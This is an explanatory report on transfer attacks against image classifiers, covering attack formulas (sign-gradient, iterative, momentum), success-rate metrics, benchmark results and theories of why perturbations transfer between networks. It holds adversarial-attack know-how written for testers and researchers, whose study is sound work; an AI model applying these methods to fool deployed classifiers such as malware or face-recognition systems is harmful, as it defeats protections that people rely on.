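# Transfer attacks on image classifiers: tuning the surrogate model and fusing the outputs of several models

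## What a transfer attack is and what a transfer test measures

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "tabby cat". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier mislabels it although a person would notice little or no difference. The most direct way to make one requires the classifier's weights. A transfer attack does not need those weights. The attacker makes the adversarial example on another classifier whose weights are available, called the surrogate model, and then tries it on the classifier of interest, called the target model. Transferability is the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another.

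### Who attacks and who tests

Security researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between.

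In a query-based attack, the attacker sends the target one input after another, adjusting each to the last reply. A transfer attack runs offline, without such queries. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and described the setting without any interaction as the hardest for the attacker. Their example is a malware author who wants to get past a victim's malware classifier but cannot query it, and so gets no feedback before the real attempt.

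*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, describes two ways to obtain a surrogate. Attackers can train a model on their own data, in which case they depend "somewhat on luck" for the attack to transfer. If the threat model allows queries, they can instead train a model to mimic the target's answers, and extra effort then raises the success rate. Academic studies mostly download networks already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and use them as both surrogates and targets. The simulated attacker is therefore better informed than the word "black-box" suggests, since NIST lists access to data distributed like the training data among the gray-box assumptions. Success rates from such studies may well overstate how often an attack would succeed against a private model trained on private images.

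Most serious users of transfer attacks are testers: developers checking a model before release, security teams, and researchers comparing defences. A white-box test measures how a model performs in the worst case, against an attacker who knows everything about it. A transfer test estimates the model's exposure to an attacker with no access to it, who is weaker but more common. MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, treats the method as a standard threat and notes that it depends on the proxy models being close enough to the target. Because testers have the target model, they can check exactly which adversarial examples worked, which the attacker cannot do.

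### Making the adversarial example

Write $x$ for the original image as a list of pixel values, $y$ for its true label, and $f$ for the surrogate, which returns a probability for every class. The loss $L(f(x), y)$ is a number that grows as the surrogate gives less probability to the true label. The attacker looks for a changed image $x'$ that makes this number as large as possible without straying far from $x$:

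$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

$\|x' - x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The images that satisfy the constraint form the "ε-ball" around $x$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the common budget of 16/255 lets each value change by at most 16 levels, about 6% of the range. Some studies limit the Euclidean length of the change instead, and the two kinds of budget are not interchangeable.

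The attacker solves this problem approximately by following the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest version, the fast gradient sign method. It takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

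The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so nearly every pixel value moves by the whole budget at once. That would be the best possible move if the loss were a straight-line function of the pixels. Over a distance of 16 levels it usually is not, and the iterative form therefore takes $T$ smaller steps and computes a fresh gradient before each:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x$$

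Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, commonly $\epsilon/T$, and $\mathrm{clip}_\epsilon$ moves any pixel that has left the ε-ball back to its edge.

The momentum form keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and steps along that total. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, defined it as

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

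with $g_0 = 0$. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the past survives, and at $\mu = 0$ the rule falls back to the plain iterative attack. The denominator is the sum of the gradient's absolute values; Dong and colleagues divide by it because gradients at different steps vary a good deal in size. In their experiments transfer peaked at a $\mu$ of about 1, where $g$ is simply the sum of all the normalised gradients so far.

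All three rules describe untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong label $y^*$, replaces $y$ with it in the loss, and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss for $y^*$ falls.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the target gets wrong or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the chosen class. With $h$ for the target and $N$ adversarial examples, the untargeted rate is

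$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[h(x'_i) \neq y_i\big]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula looks harmless, but a good deal depends on which images go into $N$. No classifier is perfect, and a target will get some pictures wrong before anybody has touched them.

Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting 1,000 ImageNet pictures that all seven of their models classified correctly. They reasoned that success rates mean little for images a model already misclassifies. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, did the same with 100 pictures and five models. The drawback is that pictures every model gets right are probably easier than average and may be harder to attack.

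The largest recent comparison, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), ran more than a hundred transfer attacks through one benchmark, TransferAttack, on a standard set of 1,000 images. Its formula for the success rate instead divides by all the adversarial examples, without excluding images the target already misclassified. One target had undergone adversarial training, which means it was trained on adversarial examples so that it would resist them. Against this target, the one-step attack scores 40.0%, the iterative attack 39.7% and the momentum attack 40.6%. Against VGG-16, an ordinary network, the same three attacks score between 36.5% and 57.9%. Because the adversarially trained target's scores hardly change with the attack, they most likely reflect its error rate on unmodified images, with little added by the perturbation.

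Other authors count changed predictions instead of wrong ones. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) defines transfer this way, so an image the target already misclassified counts only if the perturbation changes its predicted label. Suppose a target misclassifies 200 of 1,000 clean images, and the perturbation causes errors on 80 of the other 800 while leaving the 200 wrong labels as they were. Counting every wrong prediction across all 1,000 images gives a success rate of 28%. Counting only the images the target originally classified correctly gives 10%, and counting changed predictions across all 1,000 gives 8%. The same attack produces all three rates, so judging a transfer test requires the target's accuracy on clean images as well as the success rate.

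### Overfitting to the surrogate

The benchmark also makes plain why transfer needs any special effort. Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (one that builds its answer from small local filters), at a budget of 16/255, with 10 steps for the iterative and momentum attacks. They then tried them on other networks, among them ViT, a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates the patches to one another. These are some of their success rates, in per cent:

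| Attack made on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step sign method | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| Iterative | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| Momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

The iterative attack fools its own surrogate 99.6% of the time and the transformer 7.5% of the time, and some of that 7.5% may be images the transformer misclassifies even without the attack. The simpler one-step attack fails on half the images when tested on the surrogate, but it transfers better to every other network in the table. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had already reported that types of adversarial example differ in how well they transfer.

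Researchers call this gap overfitting to the surrogate. Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to training a model. The surrogate corresponds to the training data and the target to the unseen test data, so a perturbation that fits the surrogate's peculiarities too closely will not generalise. Their measurements fit this comparison. As they raised the number of iterations from 1 to 10, the plain iterative attack's success on unseen models gradually fell, while the momentum attack's held up. Successive steps of the momentum attack also pointed in more similar directions, which Dong and colleagues argue carries the image past small regions of error that exist in only one network.

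A success rate like 7.5% therefore reflects the attack as much as the target. In the same benchmark, with the same surrogate and budget, the strongest attack reaches 90.6% on the same transformer. A low success rate from a weak attack is poor evidence that a model is safe. The benchmark's 27.7% average for the iterative attack overstates transfer because it includes the 99.6% on the surrogate itself. The average over the twelve other models is 21.7%.

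### Early history

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples and reported that they transfer between networks. They split the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST training set into two halves and trained small networks on each. Adversarial examples made for one network raised the error of a differently sized network trained on the same half to 26.2%. For a network of the original size trained on the other half, the error was 5.9%. Random noise of about the same strength produced errors of 2.2% to 2.6%, so the effect on the network trained on the other half was real but small. Enlarging the perturbations by about 40% raised the two errors to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the new strength still produced errors below 3%.

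Transfer became a method of attack in 2016. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) trained a substitute model on the target's answers to chosen queries. With an improved training procedure, the substitute matched 89.28% of a target network's labels. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) showed that transfer can occur even when neither model is a neural network. Of the digits altered to fool a logistic regression model, a support vector machine misclassified 91.43% and a decision tree 87.42%. Deep networks were the most resistant, misclassifying at most 38.27% of examples made on other kinds of model. The paper also used a substitute trained on 800 queries to make classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of inputs. Because these hosted attacks used the target's answers, they are not transfer attacks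 in the strict sense.

Liu and colleagues tested strict transfer on ImageNet. Untargeted examples made on a single network fooled other networks between 61% and 95% of the time, well above the benchmark figures. This is probably mainly because their perturbations were larger, averaging about 23 levels per pixel value, which no attack with a budget of 16 can reach. Targeted examples made on one network received the chosen label from a second network at most 4% of the time. When Liu and colleagues attacked four networks together, a fifth gave the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases. They also submitted images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and label set they did not know. By their own subjective judgement, it returned labels close to the chosen one for 18% of the images made on several networks, against 2% of those made on one.

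### Ways of raising transfer

Wang and colleagues sort later methods into six groups. Momentum and related methods change how the attack turns gradients into steps. Input transformations resize, shift or mix the image before each gradient computation, so that the perturbation does not depend on one exact version of the image. Feature losses target the activations in a middle layer instead of the final output, on the intuition that middle layers differ less between networks. Generative methods train a separate network to produce the perturbation directly.

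This report covers the remaining two groups, surrogate tuning and output fusion. Surrogate tuning changes the surrogate's weights or its backward pass (the computation of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels) so that its adversarial examples transfer better. Output fusion attacks several surrogates at once by averaging their losses, probabilities or logits (the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities).

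Tuning and fusion overlap. Suya and colleagues classify attacks that use several models as "surrogate refinement", together with changes to a single model. Wang and colleagues include several self-ensembles among their ensemble attacks. A self-ensemble is a set of surrogates derived from one trained network, for instance by randomly switching off some of its units. Methods from different groups can also be combined. By default the benchmark runs its input transformations, feature losses, tuning methods and fusion methods on top of the momentum rule, so the result for a tuned ResNet-50 against the transformer should be compared with the momentum attack's 14.5% rather than the plain iterative attack's 7.5%.

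## Why a perturbation made on one network fools another

A perturbation made on one network often fools another that was trained separately, even though the two start from different random weights and may have quite different architectures. Most explanations start from either the training data or geometry. The first is that both networks learn the same fragile patterns from the data, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns misleads both. The second is that the networks' loss gradients point in similar directions and their decision boundaries (the surfaces in pixel space where the predicted label changes) lie close together. The two explanations are compatible, since networks that rely on the same patterns tend to have similar gradients, but they imply different ways to build a better surrogate.

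### Features that predict the label but are easily reversed

The data-based account comes mainly from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, for instance a measure of how furry the picture looks. In a problem with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

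$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

A useful feature is robust if it still agrees with the label on average after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small change to the input can reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training doesn't discourage such features, because using any feature that correlates with the label lowers the training loss, even if the feature is non-robust.

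Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs using two independent measurements. The first, $x_1$, averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second, $x_2$, averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both separate cats from dogs equally well. The best classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, so its score is $x_1 + 10x_2$, and a positive score means "cat". A typical cat scores 2. Lowering $x_1$ by 0.2 reduces the score to 1.8, while lowering $x_2$ by 0.2 reduces it to 0, and lowering $x_2$ any further makes the classifier label the cat a dog.

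This calculation doesn't depend on a particular network. A second classifier trained on different photographs of cats and dogs learns from data with the same averages and spreads, so it arrives at roughly the same weights and has the same weak point. Ilyas and colleagues work out the general version for two classes drawn from Gaussian distributions, and trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between how the data vary and how the attacker's budget measures distance.

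### The relabelling experiment

To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabeled to any human. They picked a wrong class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier predicted that class, and stored the perturbed image with the wrong class as its label. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unmodified photographs with correct labels.

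They chose the wrong classes in two ways: at random, or by a fixed rule that sends every class to one particular other class. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. These are the accuracies on clean test images, in per cent:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
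| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, wrong labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score about 10% on either set. The visible content of each picture doesn't match its label, so the perturbations must therefore carry patterns that help classify real photographs.

The fixed-rule result is the lowest of the three but the hardest to explain without non-robust features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explain why in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). When the wrong labels are random, a robust feature starts with no correlation to the new label, and the perturbation can push it slightly towards that label. A network might then learn a little from robust features, and Gabriel Goh had shown in a comment on the original paper that this does happen. Under the fixed rule, every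 robust feature consistently indicates the original class, which is never the image's label in the new set. A network that relied on robust features would do worse than guessing on clean images, so the 43.7% has to come from non-robust ones.

To test the link to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule set, whose perturbations they had made on a ResNet-50. They then measured how often adversarial examples from that ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of the same five architectures. The architectures that learned more from the relabelled set were also fooled more often. The account predicts this, since an architecture that can learn the ResNet-50's fragile patterns from the relabelled pictures probably learns them in normal training too. With only five points, though, the trend could partly reflect some other resemblance between the architectures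 and ResNet-50.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) studies how many independent ways there are to fool a network on a given image. The method looks for perturbations at right angles to one another that all raise the loss. If the attacker spreads the effect of the gradient evenly over $k$ such directions, each one gets $1/\sqrt{k}$ of it. So if a fifth of the gradient's effect is enough to change an image's label, that image has up to 25 independent adversarial directions.

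On handwritten digits from MNIST, with two fully connected networks of different depth, an average of 44.28 such directions fooled the source network, and 24.87 of them also fooled the target. Random perturbations from the space that these directions span fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. The often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions comes from this pair of small networks. For two convolutional networks the counts were 15.18 and 2.24, so only about 15% of the directions were shared, compared with over half for the fully connected pair. The perturbations were also large, with a Euclidean length of up to 5. A length of 5 is equivalent to changing every pixel of a digit by about 18% of its range.

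Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries by moving in a straight line from an image and recording where each model's label changed. In the adversarial direction, an ordinary neural network's label changed at an average distance of 1.64, and the gap between its boundary and that of a second, undefended model was only 0.32. When the second model was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63. A perturbation of about 2.3, a little larger than the source model requires, will usually cross both boundaries and is well within a budget of 5.

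The boundaries were also close together in directions unrelated to an attack, such as the line towards the nearest digit of another class. This suggests that the models had learned similar functions overall, and that they share errors as a result. Such agreement is not guaranteed, however. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples do not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although both are accurate and easy to fool directly.

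### A linear example

Two linear classifiers with four inputs illustrate the effect of imperfect agreement. Each computes a weighted sum of the inputs, and a positive score means the correct label. The surrogate has weights $(2, -1, 3, 1)$ and the target has weights $(1, -2, 2, -1)$. The attacker knows only the surrogate and wants to lower the score. The sign step therefore changes each input by $\epsilon$ against the sign of the surrogate's weight, lowering the first, third and fourth inputs and raising the second.

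The surrogate's score falls by $2 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 7$ times $\epsilon$. The same step on the target gives

$$\epsilon\,\big(1 \cdot 1 + (-2)(-1) + 2 \cdot 1 + (-1) \cdot 1\big) = 4\epsilon$$

An attacker with the target's own weights could have lowered the score by $(1 + 2 + 2 + 1)\epsilon = 6\epsilon$. The transferred perturbation lowers it by less because the two models' weights have opposite signs on the fourth input, so the change to that input raises the score by $\epsilon$ instead of lowering it by $\epsilon$.

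Whether the label changes depends on the target's starting score. At $3\epsilon$, the transferred step succeeds. At $5\epsilon$, a direct attack succeeds but the transferred one fails. At $7\epsilon$, both fail.

The cosine between the two weight vectors measures how closely they point the same way, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for unrelated directions to −1 for opposite ones. Here it is

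$$\frac{2 \cdot 1 + (-1)(-2) + 3 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot (-1)}{\sqrt{15}\,\sqrt{10}} = \frac{9}{12.25} = 0.73$$

If the budget limited the Euclidean length of the change, the transferred step would achieve 73% of the best possible effect, which equals the cosine. With a limit on each input, it achieves $4/6$, or 67%, because the sign step ignores the sizes of the surrogate's weights. The cosine is therefore a good but inexact guide to transfer under a pixel budget.

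### Gradient similarity and smoothness

For a neural network the loss gradient takes the place of the weights, and it differs from one image to the next. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, define the gradient similarity of a surrogate $F$ and a target $G$ at an image $x$ with label $y$ as the cosine between their gradients:

$$S(x, y) = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y) \cdot \nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y)\|_2 \; \|\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)\|_2}$$

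Here $\ell_F$ and $\ell_G$ are the two models' losses. The average of $S$ over many images describes the pair of models.

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, but a network's loss surface curves, so the gradient at the clean image becomes less accurate as the image moves away from it. Zhang and colleagues measure this curvature with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its largest eigenvalue, $\sigma$, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most. They average $\sigma$ over the data and call a model smooth if the average is small. Over a distance $\epsilon$, a linear approximation of the loss can be wrong by about $\sigma\epsilon^2/2$, so doubling $\epsilon$ quadruples the possible error.

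Gradient similarity describes whether the surrogate's first step is also a good step against the target. Smoothness describes whether that direction still works at the edge of the ε-ball, or whether the iterative attack follows curvature in the loss surface that is specific to the surrogate.

### The lower bound on transfer

Zhang and colleagues combine these quantities in a theorem adapted from earlier work by Zhuolin Yang and colleagues. The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that a perturbation $\delta$ of Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$ transfers, meaning that both models classify the clean image correctly and misclassify the perturbed one. The surrogate misclassifies perturbed images with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, and the two models misclassify clean images at rates $\gamma_F$ and $\gamma_G$.

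Two further quantities describe how far $\delta$ has to travel along each model's gradient:

$$c_F = \min_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y' \ne y} \ell_F(x+\delta, y') - \ell_F(x,y) - \bar\sigma_F\,\epsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y)\|_2}$$

$$c_G = \max_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y' \ne y} \ell_G(x+\delta, y') - \ell_G(x,y) + \bar\sigma_G\,\epsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)\|_2}$$

Here $\bar\sigma_F$ and $\bar\sigma_G$ are each model's largest curvature over the data. Any perturbation that fools the surrogate must move at least $c_F$ along the surrogate's gradient, and any perturbation that moves more than $c_G$ along the target's gradient is certain to fool the target. Curvature makes both bounds more conservative, so it enters $c_F$ and $c_G$ with opposite signs.

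The proof connects the two models through their gradient directions. Two vectors of length 1 whose cosine is $S$ lie $\sqrt{2-2S}$ apart. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ therefore moves along the target's gradient by at least the amount it moves along the surrogate's, less $\epsilon\sqrt{2-2S}$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$ that leaves a movement of $c_F - \epsilon\sqrt{2-2S}$ or more. An averaging argument then limits how often the movement can fall short of $c_G$. Subtracting the cases where the surrogate is not fooled or a clean image is already misclassified gives

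$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha) - (\gamma_F + \gamma_G) - \frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha) - c_F(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon - c_G} - \frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon - c_G}\sqrt{2 - 2\underline{S}}$$

where $\underline{S}$ is the lowest gradient similarity at any image in the data, and $c_G$ is smaller than $\epsilon$.

The guarantee rises with a stronger attack on the surrogate (smaller $\alpha$) and with fewer surrogate errors on clean images. It also rises with a smoother surrogate, whose larger $c_F$ shrinks the third term, and with higher gradient similarity, which shrinks the last term. The attacker can measure and improve the quantities that depend only on the surrogate, but $\underline{S}$ and $c_G$ depend on the unseen target.

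The theorem is nearly useless as a numerical guarantee. Suppose everything except similarity is ideal: the attack always fools the surrogate, neither model errs on clean images, $c_F$ equals $\epsilon$ and $c_G$ is zero. The bound then reduces to $1 - \sqrt{2 - 2\underline{S}}$, which is above zero only if the similarity exceeds one half. The two linear models above, with a cosine of 0.73, would get a guarantee of 27%. For two real architectures trained on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.141, and their best training method raised it by 0.078, so the bound is negative in both cases. Yet adversarial examples made on their ordinary ResNet-18 fooled VGG-16 71.4% of the time at a budget of 8/255.

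A cosine of 0.141 between the surrogate's gradient and the target's can be enough for an attack to transfer. Two random directions among the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the surrogate's gradient is far better than a random guess. Ordinary networks also have decision boundaries so close to their images that a direct attack needs only a fraction of the perturbation budget, so a perturbation that points mostly in the wrong direction can still reach the boundary. The easier a target is to fool with full knowledge of it, the less similar the surrogate has to be.

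The derivation also has a gap, because the curvature terms have to cover every point between the clean image and the perturbed one, while $\bar\sigma$ measures curvature only at the data points. The theorem is most useful as an argument about which quantities matter, and the support for that argument is empirical.

Zhang and colleagues trained many surrogates in different ways and compared their properties with the success of their attacks against fixed targets. On CIFAR-10, attack success had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.92 with gradient similarity and 0.42 to 0.77 with smoothness, depending on the target and the budget. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the ranges were 0.72 to 0.86 and 0.41 to 0.63. Together, the two properties accounted for 69% to 92% of the variance in success. Success against the targets correlated only weakly with the surrogate's accuracy and with the attack's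 success on the surrogate itself, partly because all the surrogates were accurate and easy to fool by design.

The balance between similarity and smoothness changes with the perturbation budget. Against a ResNet-50 target on CIFAR-10, the correlation for similarity fell from 0.91 at 4/255 to 0.76 at 16/255, while the correlation for smoothness rose from 0.54 to 0.75. This fits the geometry, since a small step depends mostly on its direction, while a long one also needs that direction to stay effective along its length. The ImageNette results shifted the same way, but by less.

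### Perturbations built not to transfer

If adversarial examples came only from features that every network learns, all of them would transfer. They do not, and it is possible to build examples that hardly transfer at all. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, did this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 called $f$ and ten more ResNet-18s, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, that differed from it only in their random starting weights. Instead of lowering only the loss for the wrong class $y^*$ on $f$, the attack lowered

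$$L(f(x'), y^*) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i(x'), y)$$

The added term keeps the other ten networks on the correct label $y$. The attack must therefore use whatever is peculiar to $f$.

At a budget of 8/255, the standard attack made $f$ output the chosen label 99.6% of the time, and its examples made a newly trained ResNet-18 output the same label 52.1% of the time. The modified attack still succeeded on $f$ 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of its examples transferred. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with both kinds of example. Training on the standard examples gave 23.7% accuracy on clean images, while training on the non-transferring ones gave 2.5%, which is below chance. The non-transferring perturbations contained nothing the networks could learn, so the networks learned to associate the visible content of the pictures with the wrong labels.

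Nakkiran concluded that a network has weaknesses of its own, or "bugs", alongside the features it shares with other networks. A toy problem illustrates this. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear rule classifies these images perfectly even under very large perturbations, but a ResNet-18 trained until it fits the wrong labels changes its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart.

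Ilyas and colleagues accepted all of this in their reply. They had claimed only that useful non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples. They also pointed out that the examples that did not transfer were the ones from which a new network could learn nothing useful, and that the new data point fell on the trend line from their five architectures. The exchange strengthens the data-based account of why adversarial examples transfer, but it leaves two causes for their existence.

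Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, showed that the separation also works between different architectures. Their attack raises the loss on the models it should fool and lowers it on the models it should spare. On ImageNet, ordinary adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 fooled it 99.87% of the time and VGG-16 50.28% of the time. When the attack was set to spare VGG-16, the rates were 99.63% and 0.58%. Results like these require the gradients of both models. An attacker who knows how the models were trained, but not their weights, can run the same attack on replicas. The lowest rate on the spared model was then 5.26%, compared with about 12% for an attacker who could only query the models.

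These results show that transferability depends on the perturbation as well as on the pair of networks. Two perturbations of the same image can fool the surrogate equally well, while only one of them also fools other networks. A standard attack falls between the two because it follows the surrogate's gradient, which contains both directions that transfer and directions that do not.

### Predicting transfer for a single image

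Average success rates also hide large differences between images. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) gave the attacker the target's architecture, training data and training method, but not its random starting weights. They trained one convolutional surrogate and 100 targets on MNIST and made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 digit images. An example fooled a target 8% of the time on average. Success rates were similar for examples made from the same image (a standard deviation of 0.02) but varied much more across all the images (0.18). On CIFAR-10, with 101 VGG-19 networks, the average was 36%.

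Katzir and Elovici then trained a second CIFAR-10 surrogate and ran the same attack with the same settings on both. Examples made on the two surrogates had the same outcome against a given target in 80% of cases, or 82% for targeted transfer. Most of those matches were examples that never fooled any target, and agreement dropped to 27% and 14% after the researchers removed these examples. They concluded that an attacker cannot predict whether a particular image will work. They therefore considered transfer a smaller threat than one would expect from average success rates when the attacker cannot risk a failure, as when someone tries to get past an airport's face recognition.

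Their attack makes the problem harder than usual. It moves along the surrogate's decision boundary, so its examples end up barely on the wrong side. Tramèr and colleagues' measurements imply that such examples are the least likely to transfer, because they have not moved the extra distance needed to cross the target model's boundary. An attack that uses its whole perturbation budget should give more stable results, so the claim that predicting transfer is practically impossible is too strong for that case.

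There is also evidence that the perturbation itself indicates which models it will fool. Wang, Zhang and colleagues queried two models with many adversarial examples made on a third, and sorted the examples by whether they fooled both models, only the first, only the second or neither. They then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the perturbation alone. With a separate classifier for each image class, accuracy on new perturbations was 91% to 92%, against 25% for guessing. The experiment requires many queries to the two models, which an attacker in the strict transfer setting cannot make. But it shows that transfer follows regular patterns, which a tester with full access to the target could learn.

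### Which features are most widely shared

Ilyas and colleagues treated robust and non-robust features as separate kinds. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many non-robust features are small parts of patterns a person would recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. They trained a network on randomly relabelled pictures, so that only non-robust features were useful to it, then tested it on pictures rebuilt to keep only the features of an adversarially trained network. Its accuracy was above chance, which it would not have been if the two kinds of feature had nothing in common.

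On CIFAR-10, accuracy was between 21% and 23% on most of the rebuilt test sets, compared with 10% for guessing. The stricter fixed-rule version, which rules out leakage, reached only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10. Its result on a nine-class version of ImageNet is more convincing, at 22% to 25% compared with 11% for guessing. If fragile features are tied to recognisable ones, a surrogate trained to rely on sturdier features should produce perturbations that fool more target models. Springer and colleagues report that robust classifiers are better sources of both targeted and untargeted adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues found that mild adversarial training improves a surrogate but strong adversarial training makes it worse.

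*Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared the image regions that influence the predictions of adversarially trained and ordinary networks. Adversarially trained networks relied on meaningful parts of the object, and these parts were much the same from one network to another. Ordinary networks relied on narrower regions, so perturbations made on them are probably more specific to the individual network. This evidence is only suggestive, because two networks can rely on the same region but use it differently.

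*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) measured how much the sensitive regions of pairs of classifiers overlap. The overlap was close to zero if either classifier was an ordinary network, and consistently positive if both were adversarially trained, even when their architectures differed. Transfer followed the same pattern. Within the adversarially trained group, a plain iterative attack did about as well as the strongest attack designed for transfer.

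This conflicts less than it seems to with the idea that ordinary networks share non-robust features. An ordinary network's gradient probably combines a modest part shared with other networks and a large part specific to that network. The shared part can be big enough to fool an undefended target even when the measured overlap between gradients is near zero. Adversarial training removes much of the network-specific part. The resulting networks are harder to fool, but they resemble one another, so a perturbation that fools one is likely to fool the others.

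### Shared functions and shared representations

One possible cause of the shared weaknesses is how networks represent concepts. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a network often represents more concepts than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions for different concepts then cannot all be at right angles. For example, three concepts in a two-dimensional layer fit best at angles of 120 degrees, and raising one by a unit lowers the reading of each of the others by half a unit. An attacker can exploit this by raising concepts that look irrelevant to the label.

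Stevinson and colleagues studied synthetic problems where they could control the degree of superposition, and found that superposition alone is enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. They also found that models trained on similar data develop similar patterns of interference, which would explain why perturbations transfer. This explanation complements the one based on training data, because the data determine which concepts a network has to represent in overlapping directions. How much of the transfer between full-size image classifiers superposition explains is still unknown.

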